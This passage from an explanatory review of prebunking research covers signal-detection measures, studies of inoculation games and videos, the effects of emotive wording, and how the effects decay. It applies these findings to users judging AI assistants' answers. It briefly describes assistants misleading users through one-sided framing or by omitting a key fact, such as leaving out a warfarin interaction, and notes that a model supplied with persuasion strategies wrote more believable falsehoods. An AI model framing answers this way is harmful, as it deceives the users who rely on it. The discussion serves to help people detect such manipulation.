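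Seabrooke and colleagues prefer receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which doesn't require the two bell curves to have the same width. It treats every point on a rating scale as a possible cut-off, plots the resulting pairs of hit and false-alarm rates as a curve, and measures the area under it. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative item looks more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50%. In the example, the person starts at 72% and reaches 83% if their discrimination improves.

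### When most answers are sound

Laboratory tests often contain as many manipulative items as sound ones. On such a test, the better of the two learners, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, would be right in 78% of their flags. Suppose the same learner reads 1,000 of an assistant's answers, of which 1 in 20 is manipulative. They would correctly flag 35 of the 50 manipulative answers and wrongly flag 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only about 16% of their 225 flags would be correct.

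The learner who only became more suspicious would also catch 35 manipulative answers, but would wrongly flag 356 sound ones. About 9% of their flags would be correct, down from 12% before the lesson, yet a test of manipulative items alone would show a large improvement.

At a hit rate of 70%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 4% for half of the flags to be correct. That requires a d′ of about 2.3, and a short lesson is unlikely to raise someone that far from 0.84.

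The figure of 1 in 20 is an assumption. At 1 in 5, which is roughly how often older models' summaries changed the tone of their sources, 47% of the better learner's flags would be correct. The consequences of a false alarm matter just as much. Users can tolerate quite a few false alarms if they respond to a flag by rereading the question or opening the source, but 190 false alarms for every 35 correct flags is far too many if they throw the answer away. Training can therefore produce more false alarms and still be useful if it teaches people to check flagged answers rather than disbelieve them.

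In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) point out that wrongly rejecting the truth can do more harm than believing something false. Someone who doubts sound evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may refuse one, which the researchers consider worse than believing that 5G masts cause the disease. They also cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

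### Gains in the laboratory and online

The five short videos by Roozenbeek and colleagues improved recognition of the techniques by an average d of 0.50 in the laboratory, according to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026).

Roozenbeek's team also ran videos as adverts on YouTube and quizzed viewers within a day. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports that viewers were about 5% to 10% better at naming the technique than people who had not seen the adverts. That benefit is much smaller than the laboratory figure might suggest, but the adverts reached people who had come to YouTube to watch something else.

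Biddlestone and colleagues tested newer videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Each person watched either a video about one manipulation technique or Lionel Messi's football highlights, then rated both manipulative and sound items. The three techniques were scapegoating, discrediting opponents through personal attacks, and decontextualisation (leaving out essential context). Decontextualisation is the closest of the three to an AI assistant presenting a one-sided selection of information.

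The effects were small, with d between about 0.08 and 0.38 across outcomes. The 50-second scapegoating video improved people's ability to rate manipulative items as more manipulative than sound ones (d = 0.08), as did the decontextualisation video (d = 0.10). At a d of 0.10, a randomly chosen viewer would outscore a randomly chosen member of the control group only 53% of the time. The 20-second versions of these two videos had no significant effect on this measure.

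But there was little sign that the videos added suspicion. The scapegoating video made manipulative items seem more manipulative (d = 0.11) and left ratings of the matching sound items almost unchanged (d = 0.02). No video significantly changed ratings of the sound items for the technique it taught. With a sample this large, a substantial increase in suspicion would very likely have shown up.

The study also asked people to name the technique in each item, with "None of the above" as an option. On average, they correctly identified decontextualisation in 36% of the items that used it, compared with 53% for scapegoating and 58% for discrediting. They correctly chose "None of the above" for only 39% to 58% of the sound items, depending on the technique, so they saw a technique in roughly half of the items that had none. People are more likely to pick a technique when they are given a list.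 A user reading an assistant's answer has no such list, so they probably raise fewer false alarms but also miss more techniques.

Google had shown these videos to YouTube and Meta users in five countries before the 2024 European elections, in a campaign that reached more than 120 million people on YouTube. Its surveys found an average improvement of 1.53%, which Biddlestone and colleagues estimate would correspond to about 9% in a laboratory. Adverts are cheap enough that even a 1.5% improvement may justify a campaign. A school or employer with half an hour for training would want a larger improvement.

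The Instagram study looks far more impressive. Its 19-second advert warned British users aged 18 to 34 about emotional manipulation, using an invented headline that linked yoga to a terrifying cancer. One to ten days later, they saw another headline in a poll. In the treated group, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, almost the same gap, though the later respondents were probably different people.

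The advert may not have caused the whole 21-point gap. Instagram doesn't allow full randomisation, and the researchers polled only those treated users who had watched at least half of the video. To get 403 answers from each group, they had to target 188,137 control users but only 45,285 treated users, so the treated users were about four times as likely to answer. People who watch half an advert and then take a quiz about it may well be more attentive than the average user, even without the lesson.

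The poll also had only one headline, which was manipulative, and two possible answers. It included no sound headline, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate, and an advert that taught people to see emotional manipulation everywhere would have produced the same result. The control group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the wrong answer must have attracted them. A different headline might have produced quite a different gap between the groups.

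*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation (d = −0.36) and raised that of real information (d = 0.20). It also improved discernment (d = 0.20).

Real information became more credible, whereas general suspicion would make it less credible. However, the pooled studies include both lessons on techniques and lessons on specific claims, and the latter often tell people what is true. Someone who has just read that scientists agree about global warming will find that claim more credible. Lu and colleagues found a stronger effect on real information in studies of climate change, which fits this explanation. The results also varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to what any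 particular lesson will do.

Only 12 of the 42 studies contributed to the figure for discernment. These 12 come from five articles, at least two of them by Sander van der Linden's group. For health topics, where only two studies measured discernment, the improvement was 0.06 and not statistically significant.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) reports the most discouraging result. Treated participants each read one of six short messages, then 20 real tweets attacking climate science or climate policy. The tweets weakened belief in climate change and made people worse at telling true climate statements from false ones. The six messages gave almost no protection, with every effect below 0.20, although five of them had increased people's motivation to resist persuasion.

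One of these messages told readers that climate scientists agree, and another that the scientists were trustworthy. Others appealed to moral values or positive emotions, or asked readers to think about accuracy. Most resemble the supporting reasons that protected McGuire's students least, and none explained how a misleading argument works, as a lesson on the false dilemma would. The study is good evidence that a short supportive message won't protect readers against 20 hostile ones, but it provides much less evidence about technique training.

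### The dispute over games

The argument about suspicion began with *Bad News*, a game in which players spread misinformation. Its makers reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied ROC analysis to data from five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true from fake.

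They had good reason to insist on comparable headlines. In the first evaluation of *Bad News*, with about 14,000 players, discrimination between true and fake headlines improved (d = 0.17). But the researchers had invented the fake headlines, while the true ones had received so much news coverage that players rated them close to the top of the scale before the game. Players could hardly become less suspicious of headlines they already accepted, and any extra suspicion would show up mainly on the fakes.

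In an Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues, 1,002 participants improved by a d of 0.45, with no such ceiling on the true headlines. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order. Discrimination barely changed (d = 0.04), and the data were about ten times as likely if the game had no effect as if it had one.

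This new test found no significant rise in suspicion either (d = 0.10), so it doesn't support the claim that *Bad News* only makes people distrustful. But each test had six fake headlines and only two true ones, which is a very rough measure of how one person treats true news. The researchers also chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.30, so they could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

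Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and neither increased response bias. Stafford describes their ROC curves, in which the trained group did better than the control group at every level of suspicion. If discrimination improved and bias did not change, trained people should have raised fewer false alarms.

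The two camps may disagree less about discrimination than their conclusions suggest. Seabrooke and colleagues list 15 estimates from earlier *Bad News* experiments of how much players' discrimination changed. Fourteen are positive, and 13 of those lie between 0.02 and 0.20. Most are not statistically significant on their own, but if the game had no effect, we would expect about half to be negative. A small real improvement would produce this pattern, in which most individual experiments find no significant effect but a large pooled analysis does. Practice could also produce it, since most of the estimates compare the same people before and after the game.

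The median of the 15 estimates for recognition is 0.09. The median of the 14 estimates for suspicion is 0.27, about three times as large. Some of that increase does not come from the training. In an early experiment by Maertens and colleagues, suspicion rose by a d of 1.40 among players, but also by 0.55 in the control group. Rating dubious headlines twice seems to make people more suspicious. Comparing players with controls removes this effect, and players still became more suspicious than controls in this experiment and two others on the list, all small, with fewer than 200 people each.

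The mix of true and false headlines in a test can also make people suspicious. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* suggests that general scepticism may partly result from how researchers design these studies, for instance when false items outnumber true ones. If six of every eight headlines are fake, people have good reason to answer "fake" more readily, and they might not carry that suspicion into their ordinary reading. A test of AI answers with a realistic share of sound ones would avoid this problem, but it would need many more answers to include enough manipulative ones.

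### Who ran the experiments

Stafford accepts that the analysis by Simchon and colleagues meets a high standard, with open data and a plan registered in advance, but he is concerned that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, pooling them will make the result more precise but still wrong. He suggests that the misinformation in the tests might have had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, in which case people could improve on the tests without improving much at anything else.

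This is a fair reason to give the 33 experiments less weight than their number suggests, though Stafford says he doesn't know of any such flaw. The objection also applies to some of the critics' evidence, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies from the same group. If the headlines were unrealistic, we can't learn much about ordinary news from that analysis either.

Stafford gives more weight to an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. He reads it as showing more suspicion and no better discrimination in newly collected data. But Hoes and colleagues examined measures such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, so their result raises a concern about efforts against misinformation in general and cannot show whether a lesson on the false dilemma also increases suspicion.

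*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (2025), by a separate team, is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once through their results against control groups. It covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and concludes that inoculation made people more suspicious without making them better at telling misinformation from accurate information. According to its supplementary tables, inoculation changed discrimination ability (d′) by 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.127 to 0.144, and shifted the cut-off towards suspicion by 0.104, with a range from 0.008 to 0.212.

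For the person who flagged 50% of manipulative items and 20% of sound ones, a shift of that size would raise the figures to about 54% and 23%, a modest increase in suspicion. The estimate rests on only 729 inoculated people out of 19,260 in the main analysis, and its range for discrimination includes a small improvement. It is independent evidence against a large benefit, but too weak to overturn the result from 33 experiments.

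In the same analysis, paying people for correct answers raised d′ by 0.199 and left their cut-off about where it was. Our imaginary reader would then flag 54% of manipulative items and only 17% of sound ones. Payment doesn't teach people what a false dilemma is, so if it works better than lessons, they must already have some ability that they don't bother to use, much like the debate audiences who noticed more dodges once researchers asked them to judge relevance. If so, a well-timed reminder to check an answer might help users as much as learning another technique.

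Other reviews don't settle the dispute. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but it covers only how people respond to misleading content, so it can't separate better recognition from added suspicion. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay are preparing a signal detection analysis of many kinds of intervention, following a plan they registered in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024). In a June 2025 presentation, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they still considered it unclear whether such interventions improve people's judgement or just make them more sceptical. The 13 experiments they had collected by then tested measures such as warning labels and media literacy, but not inoculation.

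Short technique lessons probably improve discrimination slightly, by a d of perhaps 0.1 to 0.2. Videos seem to do so without much added suspicion. The evidence on games is more mixed, and how a game ends may matter. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues, listed by Seabrooke and colleagues, 2,558 people played *Bad News*, and some also did exercises with feedback. Those who only played became more suspicious (d = 0.35) and no better at discriminating (d = −0.05). With feedback, suspicion rose by less than half as much (d = 0.16) and discrimination improved very slightly (d = 0.06). The gain is small, but it suggests that people need to find out when they have wrongly flagged a sound item.

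### From headlines to AI answers

How much extra suspicion matters depends on how suspicious people are to begin with. When judging news, they already lean towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). Such readers don't need more suspicion. By contrast, most of the book shoppers never suspected the chatbot. A lower threshold for suspicion could help them even without any gain in skill, provided they didn't apply it to every assistant and every question.

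When d′ and c are calculated over all items together, they don't show whether people are even-handed. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third factor, myside bias, the tendency to accept information that agrees with one's views and reject information that doesn't. A lesson could give people new words for dismissing answers they dislike. They would then flag more of the slanted answers from the other side and fewer from their own, and the two changes could cancel out in the averages. To detect this, researchers would have to score the answers people agree with separately from those they disagree with.

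Stafford's worry about unrealistic signs is most serious for AI answers. One of Biddlestone and colleagues' scapegoating items reads "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!" Its non-manipulative counterpart calmly gives the percentage of Americans with a shopping addiction. A reader can tell the two apart by the exclamation mark, without recognizing the scapegoating. But an AI summary of a mechanic's report has the same even tone whether it mentions the rust or leaves it out. If people have been relying on tone, their d′ for headlines will overestimate how well they can judge such answers, and training that makes them more sensitive to tone won't help them notice the omission.

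## From naming a technique to judging what it carries

Tone can mislead a reader in either direction. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that makes blood slower to clot, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Two assistants might reply as follows:

- "Please don't! Ibuprofen on top of warfarin can cause horrifying internal bleeding, and it can kill you. Ring your pharmacist and ask for something safer."
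- "Ibuprofen is a common choice for back pain, and most adults tolerate it well for a few days. Without a prescription, the usual maximum is 1,200 mg a day."

The first reply is emotive and right. The second is calm, and each of its sentences is true, but it leads the user to a dangerous conclusion because it leaves out the warfarin.

Someone who has just watched a video on emotionally manipulative language will notice the emotive wording in the first reply and find nothing wrong with the second. If they take emotive wording as a sign of falsehood, they will reject the good advice and follow the bad, which leaves them worse off than if they hadn't watched the video.

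Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist who studies misinformation, says in Cornell Chronicle's *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a ‘prebunking’ technique* that some things really are disgusting and that legitimate news outlets use emotional language too. Whether becoming more sensitive to such language helps depends on whether the emotional material people see is mostly true or mostly false.

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

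$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{technique} \mid \text{misleading})}{P(\text{technique} \mid \text{sound})}$$

The "odds" here are the odds that an answer is misleading, before and after the reader spots a technique in it. Suppose again that 1 answer in 20 is misleading, and that emotive wording is twice as common in misleading answers as in sound ones. A reader who spots emotive wording should raise their estimate that the answer is misleading from 5% to about 9.5%. Even if they could always tell emotive wording from calm wording, about nine in ten of the answers they rejected for being emotive would be sound. And if assistants mostly use such wording for real dangers, spotting it should make the reader slightly more trusting.

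### Emotional headlines, true and false

Most early tests of technique training couldn't detect this problem because they used invented posts with no claims that could be judged true or false. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 7,286 people. They used headlines based on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. Two members of the team, Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky, had also worked on the original study of the prebunking videos, so the criticism came partly from insiders.

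The video on emotional manipulation again helped people identify emotional manipulation, but it did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

The team then combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether something is true. Researchers first used these prompts to reduce the sharing of false news. According to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, people often forget to consider accuracy when they decide what to share, and rating a single neutral headline beforehand makes them more discerning. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* covers 20 American experiments in which the prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines. In the eight experiments with attention checks, the third of participants who failed most of the checks showed no significant benefit.

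Pennycook describes the combined version as the 90-second video with a little extra material around it that reminds viewers to be vigilant and to make sure what they believe is true. This version did improve truth discernment, by raising belief in true headlines. Perhaps the reminder stopped viewers from dismissing a true story just because it was emotive.

Even untrained readers discount emotive wording. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested calm and emotive versions of the same false claims on about 2,000 people in two experiments. People believed the emotive versions less, by 4.1% in one experiment and 9.8% in the other. The paper also reanalysed answers from 509 untrained participants in one of the five headline studies. Emotive wording lowered their belief in true headlines too, but the drop was 2.5 times as large for false ones.

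When half the headlines are false, as in that study, this habit improves people's judgement overall. Phillips and colleagues point out that most people see far more true content than false, and that the habit can then do harm. If every lost point of belief counts equally, the harm outweighs the benefit once true claims outnumber false ones by more than 2.5 to 1. A good assistant's ratio of sound to unsound answers is probably well above that.

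In these experiments, people found a false claim easier to believe when it was worded calmly. A lesson on emotive wording therefore strengthens people's existing suspicion of such wording and directs it away from the more convincing falsehoods.

### A briefing on thirteen kinds of persuasion

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a reminder meant to stop people from treating persuasion as proof of falsehood. To choose which techniques to teach, they first had the language model GPT-4o label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Two researchers then sorted the labels into 48 strategies, and the strategies into 13 groups.

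Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Distortion of information (34%) was much more common than fabrication (12%). Cherry-picking, the strategy closest to a one-sided AI summary, appeared in 20% of the claims, and false dilemmas in only 2%.

These figures help a teacher choose which techniques to include, but they can't show how suspicious a technique should make anyone. Fact-checkers had rated 76% of the claims false and only 4% true. Knowing that most of these claims appeal to authority is of little use without knowing how often accurate statements do the same, because Bayes' rule requires both rates.

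In July 2026, the team randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five briefings. Each person then rated how believable 20 short claims about recent events were (7 true, 13 false), on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap in the last column is their discernment.

| Briefing | What people read | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Task instructions only | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 |
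| Reminder only | Persuasion is not proof of falsehood | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
| Accuracy prompt | Ask yourself whether each claim is accurate | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Strategies only | The 13 groups, how common they are and which occur together, then three practice claims with feedback | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| Full briefing | The strategies, the practice and the reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

The reminder told people that true claims can also use emotion or authority, and that they should treat a persuasion strategy as "one signal among others, not as proof a claim is false".

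The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.15, p = .39 after correction for multiple tests). Short technique lessons generally seem to have effects of about this size. Detecting such an effect reliably would take roughly 700 people in each group, and these groups had about 150, so the experiment leaves open whether the briefing helps on average.

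The clearer result is that the effect of the briefings depended on how familiar people were with the topic (p = .0004), a comparison the team had planned in advance. The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points on topics participants called unfamiliar (plausible range 0.03 to 0.80) and by 0.04 on familiar ones (−0.43 to 0.50). Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, so they gain more from knowing what the presentation can mean. If so, briefings could suit users of AI assistants, who often ask about things they don't know. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced those ratings. And in the FrameRef experiment, wording seemed to sway people most on topics they felt they knew, where this briefing had less effect.

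Belief in true claims stayed between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, including people who learned the strategies without the reminder. The data rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. The human experiment therefore provides no evidence that people needed the reminder to avoid becoming cynical.

The choice of claims may have made cynicism hard to detect, though. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, and its instructions for four out of five included a list of persuasion strategies. The true claims came from news reports and official sources, and most were dry, such as the number of electoral votes Donald Trump won in 2024. Persuasion techniques were probably much more common in the false claims, so a reader who took every technique as a sign of a lie could still have scored well. Pennycook's team made a harder test by putting emotive wording into true headlines as well as false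 ones, which may be why knowing a technique didn't help by itself in that study.

People also made little visible use of the lesson. They had to explain each rating in their own words, and only 4.1% of explanations for false claims named one of the taught strategies after the full briefing, compared with 1.3% without a briefing. Learning the strategies also took work. The median participant finished the study in 33 minutes with the full briefing and 26 without one. In the two groups that learned the strategies, 85% of participants finished, compared with 92% in the others, so those who remained may have been more patient than average.

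### The same briefings for language models

Guo and colleagues also gave the five briefings to GPT-4o-mini, which simulated 50 American adults and rated 240 false claims and 40 true ones. The full briefing widened the model's gap by 1.29 points, from 0.77 to 2.06, which is more than five times the gain in people.

The model had much more room to improve than people did. Its score after the full briefing was almost the same as people's score without one. It also had to name the strategies in every claim before rating it, whereas people practised on three claims and could then forget about the strategies. Someone reading an assistant's answer is in the same position as those participants, since nobody asks them to name the strategies it uses.

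In a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team found the harm they had looked for in people. This comparison used the 40 true claims and only those false claims for which the model reported having no factual basis. After learning the strategies without the reminder, the model rated true claims at 4.82, down from 5.26, and false claims at 4.38, as before, so the gap between them halved from 0.88 to 0.44. One possible reason is that several of the true claims cited bodies such as the FBI, and an appeal to authority is the most common strategy on the list. When the team added the reminder, the model rated true claims at 5.40 and false ones at 3.44, a gap of 1.96.

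GPT-4o-mini improved with the strategies alone, so the reminder prevented harm in only one of the two models. Both are small models from 2024 and 2025, and their results are weak evidence about how people learn. Still, the reminder is only three sentences long, so a lesson could include it with almost no added reading.

The strategies are also useful to anyone who wants to deceive. With them in its instructions, GPT-4o wrote false claims that simulated readers rated up to 2.94 out of 7 for believability, compared with 2.68 without them. Guo and colleagues therefore release the text of the strategy briefings only on request.

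### Restating the answer in another frame

An accuracy prompt works best when the problem is a false statement, and a framing shift may not contain one. Someone who reads the calm reply about ibuprofen and asks "Is this accurate?" will correctly answer yes for every sentence, and may then take the tablets. They need to ask whether their conclusion follows from the reply.

One way to test this is to restate the content in a different frame and check whether the conclusion still holds. The emotive reply, restated plainly, becomes "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises your risk of serious bleeding." The user should still ask the pharmacist for an alternative. The emotion added urgency, but the conclusion didn't depend on it, so the user can keep the advice even if they dislike how the assistant gave it.

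The calm reply is about most adults, so the user can check it by restating it about themselves: "I take warfarin, and ibuprofen is safe for me." Nothing in the reply supports that claim. The user had assumed they were like most adults, and can now ask whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

Restating also works for numbers. If the used-car buyer restates a 60% chance of passing as a 40% chance of failing and then hesitates, they were responding partly to the wording and should reconsider how much risk they will accept.

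Neither Pennycook's team nor Guo's taught people to restate answers this way, so the suggestion is an inference from their results. Restating an answer doesn't check its facts, and it may even make a false claim more convincing, since people in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues believed false claims more readily in calm wording. After restating an alarming claim plainly, a reader still has to ask whether it is true, so the accuracy prompt belongs at that point. Restating also can't supply a fact that the assistant left out, though it can show the reader that something is missing. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of media bias and propaganda techniques, recognising a technique does not automatically lead people to resist it.

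Readers who restate an answer only after noticing a technique will examine emotive replies and accept calm ones unchecked. When the answer concerns a medicine, a contract or a large purchase, it makes more sense to restate it even if nothing in it looks wrong.

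## How long the effect lasts and what restores it

Someone who learns to restate an assistant's answer may not need the habit until a month later, when they ask about a medicine or a contract. By then they may have forgotten the lesson, or they may remember it but not bother to use it.

The most thorough work on this is the 2025 paper by Maertens and colleagues on psychological booster shots. They ran five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans, who received a lesson as a text, a game or a video. Some took a test immediately, and others about ten days or a month later. Some also received a booster, a short repeat or reminder of the lesson, after about ten days.

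### Text, game and video over a month

The text covered the scientific consensus on climate change and the misleading petition against it. Afterwards, readers saw the petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). When readers saw the petition immediately after the preparation stage, the average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among unprepared readers and rose from 85% to 92% among prepared readers.

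Players of the game, *Bad News*, rated the reliability of misleading posts. Viewers of the video, a 30-second lesson on emotional language, rated how manipulative they found a mix of manipulative and neutral posts. The table shows each lesson's advantage over the control group as Cohen's d.

| Lesson | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
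| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text and the video still had an effect after a month, while the game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. But the three lessons are hard to compare. The text covered the same question that readers later answered, so part of its effect may come from remembering a fact. The game groups were small, averaging 135 people instead of the planned 220. The game's effect at nine days could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.50, which is nearly two-thirds of its original size.

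Maertens and colleagues write in their summary that videos can remain effective for a month, but in their discussion they say that videos lost their significant effect within two weeks unless people received a booster. These statements probably differ because the experiments tested people differently. In one of the earlier video experiments, each person took a single test, either straight after the video or two weeks later. In the experiment shown in the table, everyone rated ten posts straight after the video and took the test again a month later. That first test seems to have helped them remember the lesson.

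### Tests that work as boosters

The group had seen something similar before. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, had people play either *Bad News* or Tetris and rate the reliability of headlines. In one experiment, they rated headlines again at regular intervals for three months. In another, they did so only once more, after two months. Here is how much the *Bad News* players' average ratings had changed since before the game, minus the change among the Tetris players:

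| Headlines and testing | Straight after the game | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, regular tests for three months | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Fake, no tests for two months | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| True, regular tests for three months | −0.43 | −0.15 |
| True, no tests for two months | −0.27 | +0.15 |

In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, players who were tested regularly doubted fake headlines as much after three months as on the first day. Without regular tests, about two-thirds of the effect had gone after two months, and what remained was no longer statistically significant. Players had also begun to doubt true headlines, but most of that wore off even with regular tests. Encouragingly, this suggests that the tests preserved the ability to recognise fake headlines more than they preserved general suspicion. However, fewer than 60 players completed each of these experiments,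 and each used only three true headlines, which the researchers consider too few for a reliable measure. In a third experiment, the researchers found that people had not simply memorised the headlines.

Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, tested this explanation. They showed people a prebunking video and gave only some of them a test straight afterwards. When everyone took a test 48 hours later, those who had taken the first test were still better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42). The others were no better (d = 0.01). An experiment with a game had very similar results, and the early test improved people's memory of the lesson.

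Many follow-up studies are hard to interpret because they test people immediately after training to get a result for comparison, and that first test changes the later result. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing different people at each delay, as Maertens and colleagues did for the text and the game. But this requires several times as many participants and can't show how any one person's skill changes.

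People who see a prebunking advert usually don't take a test afterwards, so studies with early tests are a poor guide to how long adverts work. The APA states that protection lasts at least a week and can last three months or more with brief reminders, but few viewers of an advert will get them. The Instagram advert's apparent effect after five months is hard to reconcile with a video whose effect disappeared within 48 hours. This is one more reason to suspect that the Instagram groups differed from the start.

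### Forgetting the lesson or losing the motivation

A lesson might wear off because people forget it, because they stop caring enough to use it, or both. People who forget need to hear again how the technique works, but a new warning might be enough for those who stop caring.

To find out which it was, Maertens and colleagues measured both memory and motivation. They tested memory with 12 factual questions, such as which example the video had used. They measured motivation by asking people to rate statements, such as one saying that thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it. Memory was the better predictor in all three formats, and in the game experiment motivation made a significant difference only by improving memory.

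These are correlations, and an attentive person will tend both to remember a video and to do well on a test about it. The last experiment provides stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the booster. Nine days after the lesson on emotional language, viewers saw one of four videos:

| Second video | d after 29 days |
|---|---|
| Unrelated control video | 0.23 |
| Threat booster: a warning with emotional music but no explanation | 0.26 |
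| The original lesson again | 0.25 |
| Memory booster: the explanation again, without the warning or the music | 0.44 |

Only the memory booster made much difference. Viewers who received it showed a larger effect than the 0.30 measured on the first day, but the 0.30 includes the roughly 60% of people who didn't complete the study. Those who stayed for all three sessions may have been keener to learn.

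The threat booster video didn't raise motivation (d = 0.02), so its failure doesn't show that motivation is unimportant. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted in the *Peer Review File* that a warning without content would work. Paying people for correct answers, which improved discrimination in the network meta-analysis of prebunking, may be a better test of whether motivation matters.

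Memory doesn't fully explain the results either. Seeing the original lesson twice raised scores on the memory questions slightly more than the memory booster did (d = 0.33 against 0.27), yet people who saw it twice judged posts hardly any better than people who had no booster. The questions may not measure what matters most, whether people think of the technique when they see a new post. Some of the memory booster's advantage could also be due to chance.

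Maertens and colleagues settle on a memory-motivation model. People who want to resist manipulation learn the lesson better, and how well they remember it then largely determines how long it protects them. If this is right, the first lesson should start with a warning, and later reminders should focus on how the technique works. The reminders can also be brief, because the 30-second video on emotional language worked as well as the full version of nearly two minutes.

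### A worked example of decay

The text experiment has enough measurements for a rough estimate of how quickly the effect fades. The simplest model is exponential decay, in which the same fraction of the effect disappears each day:

$$d(t) = d_0\, e^{-kt}$$

Here *d₀* is the initial effect, *t* is the number of days since the lesson and *k* is the rate of decay. The effect fell from 0.739 to 0.384 in eight days, so

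$$k = \frac{\ln(0.739 / 0.384)}{8} \approx 0.082$$

At this rate, the effect halves every eight and a half days, and only 0.07 would be left after 29 days. The researchers found 0.28. Between day 8 and day 29, the effect decayed at a rate of only 0.015 a day, which would halve it in about 47 days. Maertens and colleagues compare the decline to an exponential forgetting curve. They are right that most of the loss comes early, but a single exponential curve fits these three averages badly. (The plausible range at day 29 is 0.09 to 0.47, so the true curve could be closer to exponential than the averages suggest.)

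Among readers who saw the text a second time, after about eight days, the effect was 0.48 on day 29, about 21 days after this booster. If the booster had only restored the effect to its level after the first reading, we would expect about 0.32 by then. The higher figure is consistent with people forgetting more slowly when they learn something twice. But its plausible range, 0.29 to 0.66, includes 0.32, and the difference between readers with and without a booster was not statistically significant.

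The effect between day 8 and day 29 can be estimated fairly safely, since a straight line and an exponential curve both give 0.33 at the midpoint. Estimates for the first week are riskier, because the effect could have dropped within two days and then levelled off. Nothing justifies extending the curve past the last measurement. For day 60, the early rate of decay gives an effect of 0.01, while the later rate gives 0.18.

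These figures are also averages over different groups of people. If the average effect halves, everyone may have lost half of their protection, or half the people may have lost all of it. A booster at a fixed interval would suit the first case. In the second, a quick quiz to find the people who had forgotten would make more sense.

A reviewer of the paper objected to calling a month "long-term", since nobody would say that of a vaccine whose protection lasted only a month. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers use the term for anything longer than a few seconds, but they added a note that psychological inoculation wears off faster than a vaccine and generally protects less.

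### Whether daily use provides practice

If tests help people retain a lesson, daily use of an assistant might replace boosters by giving users practice, but only if they encounter framing shifts and look for them. Ideally, they would also find out when they were wrong.

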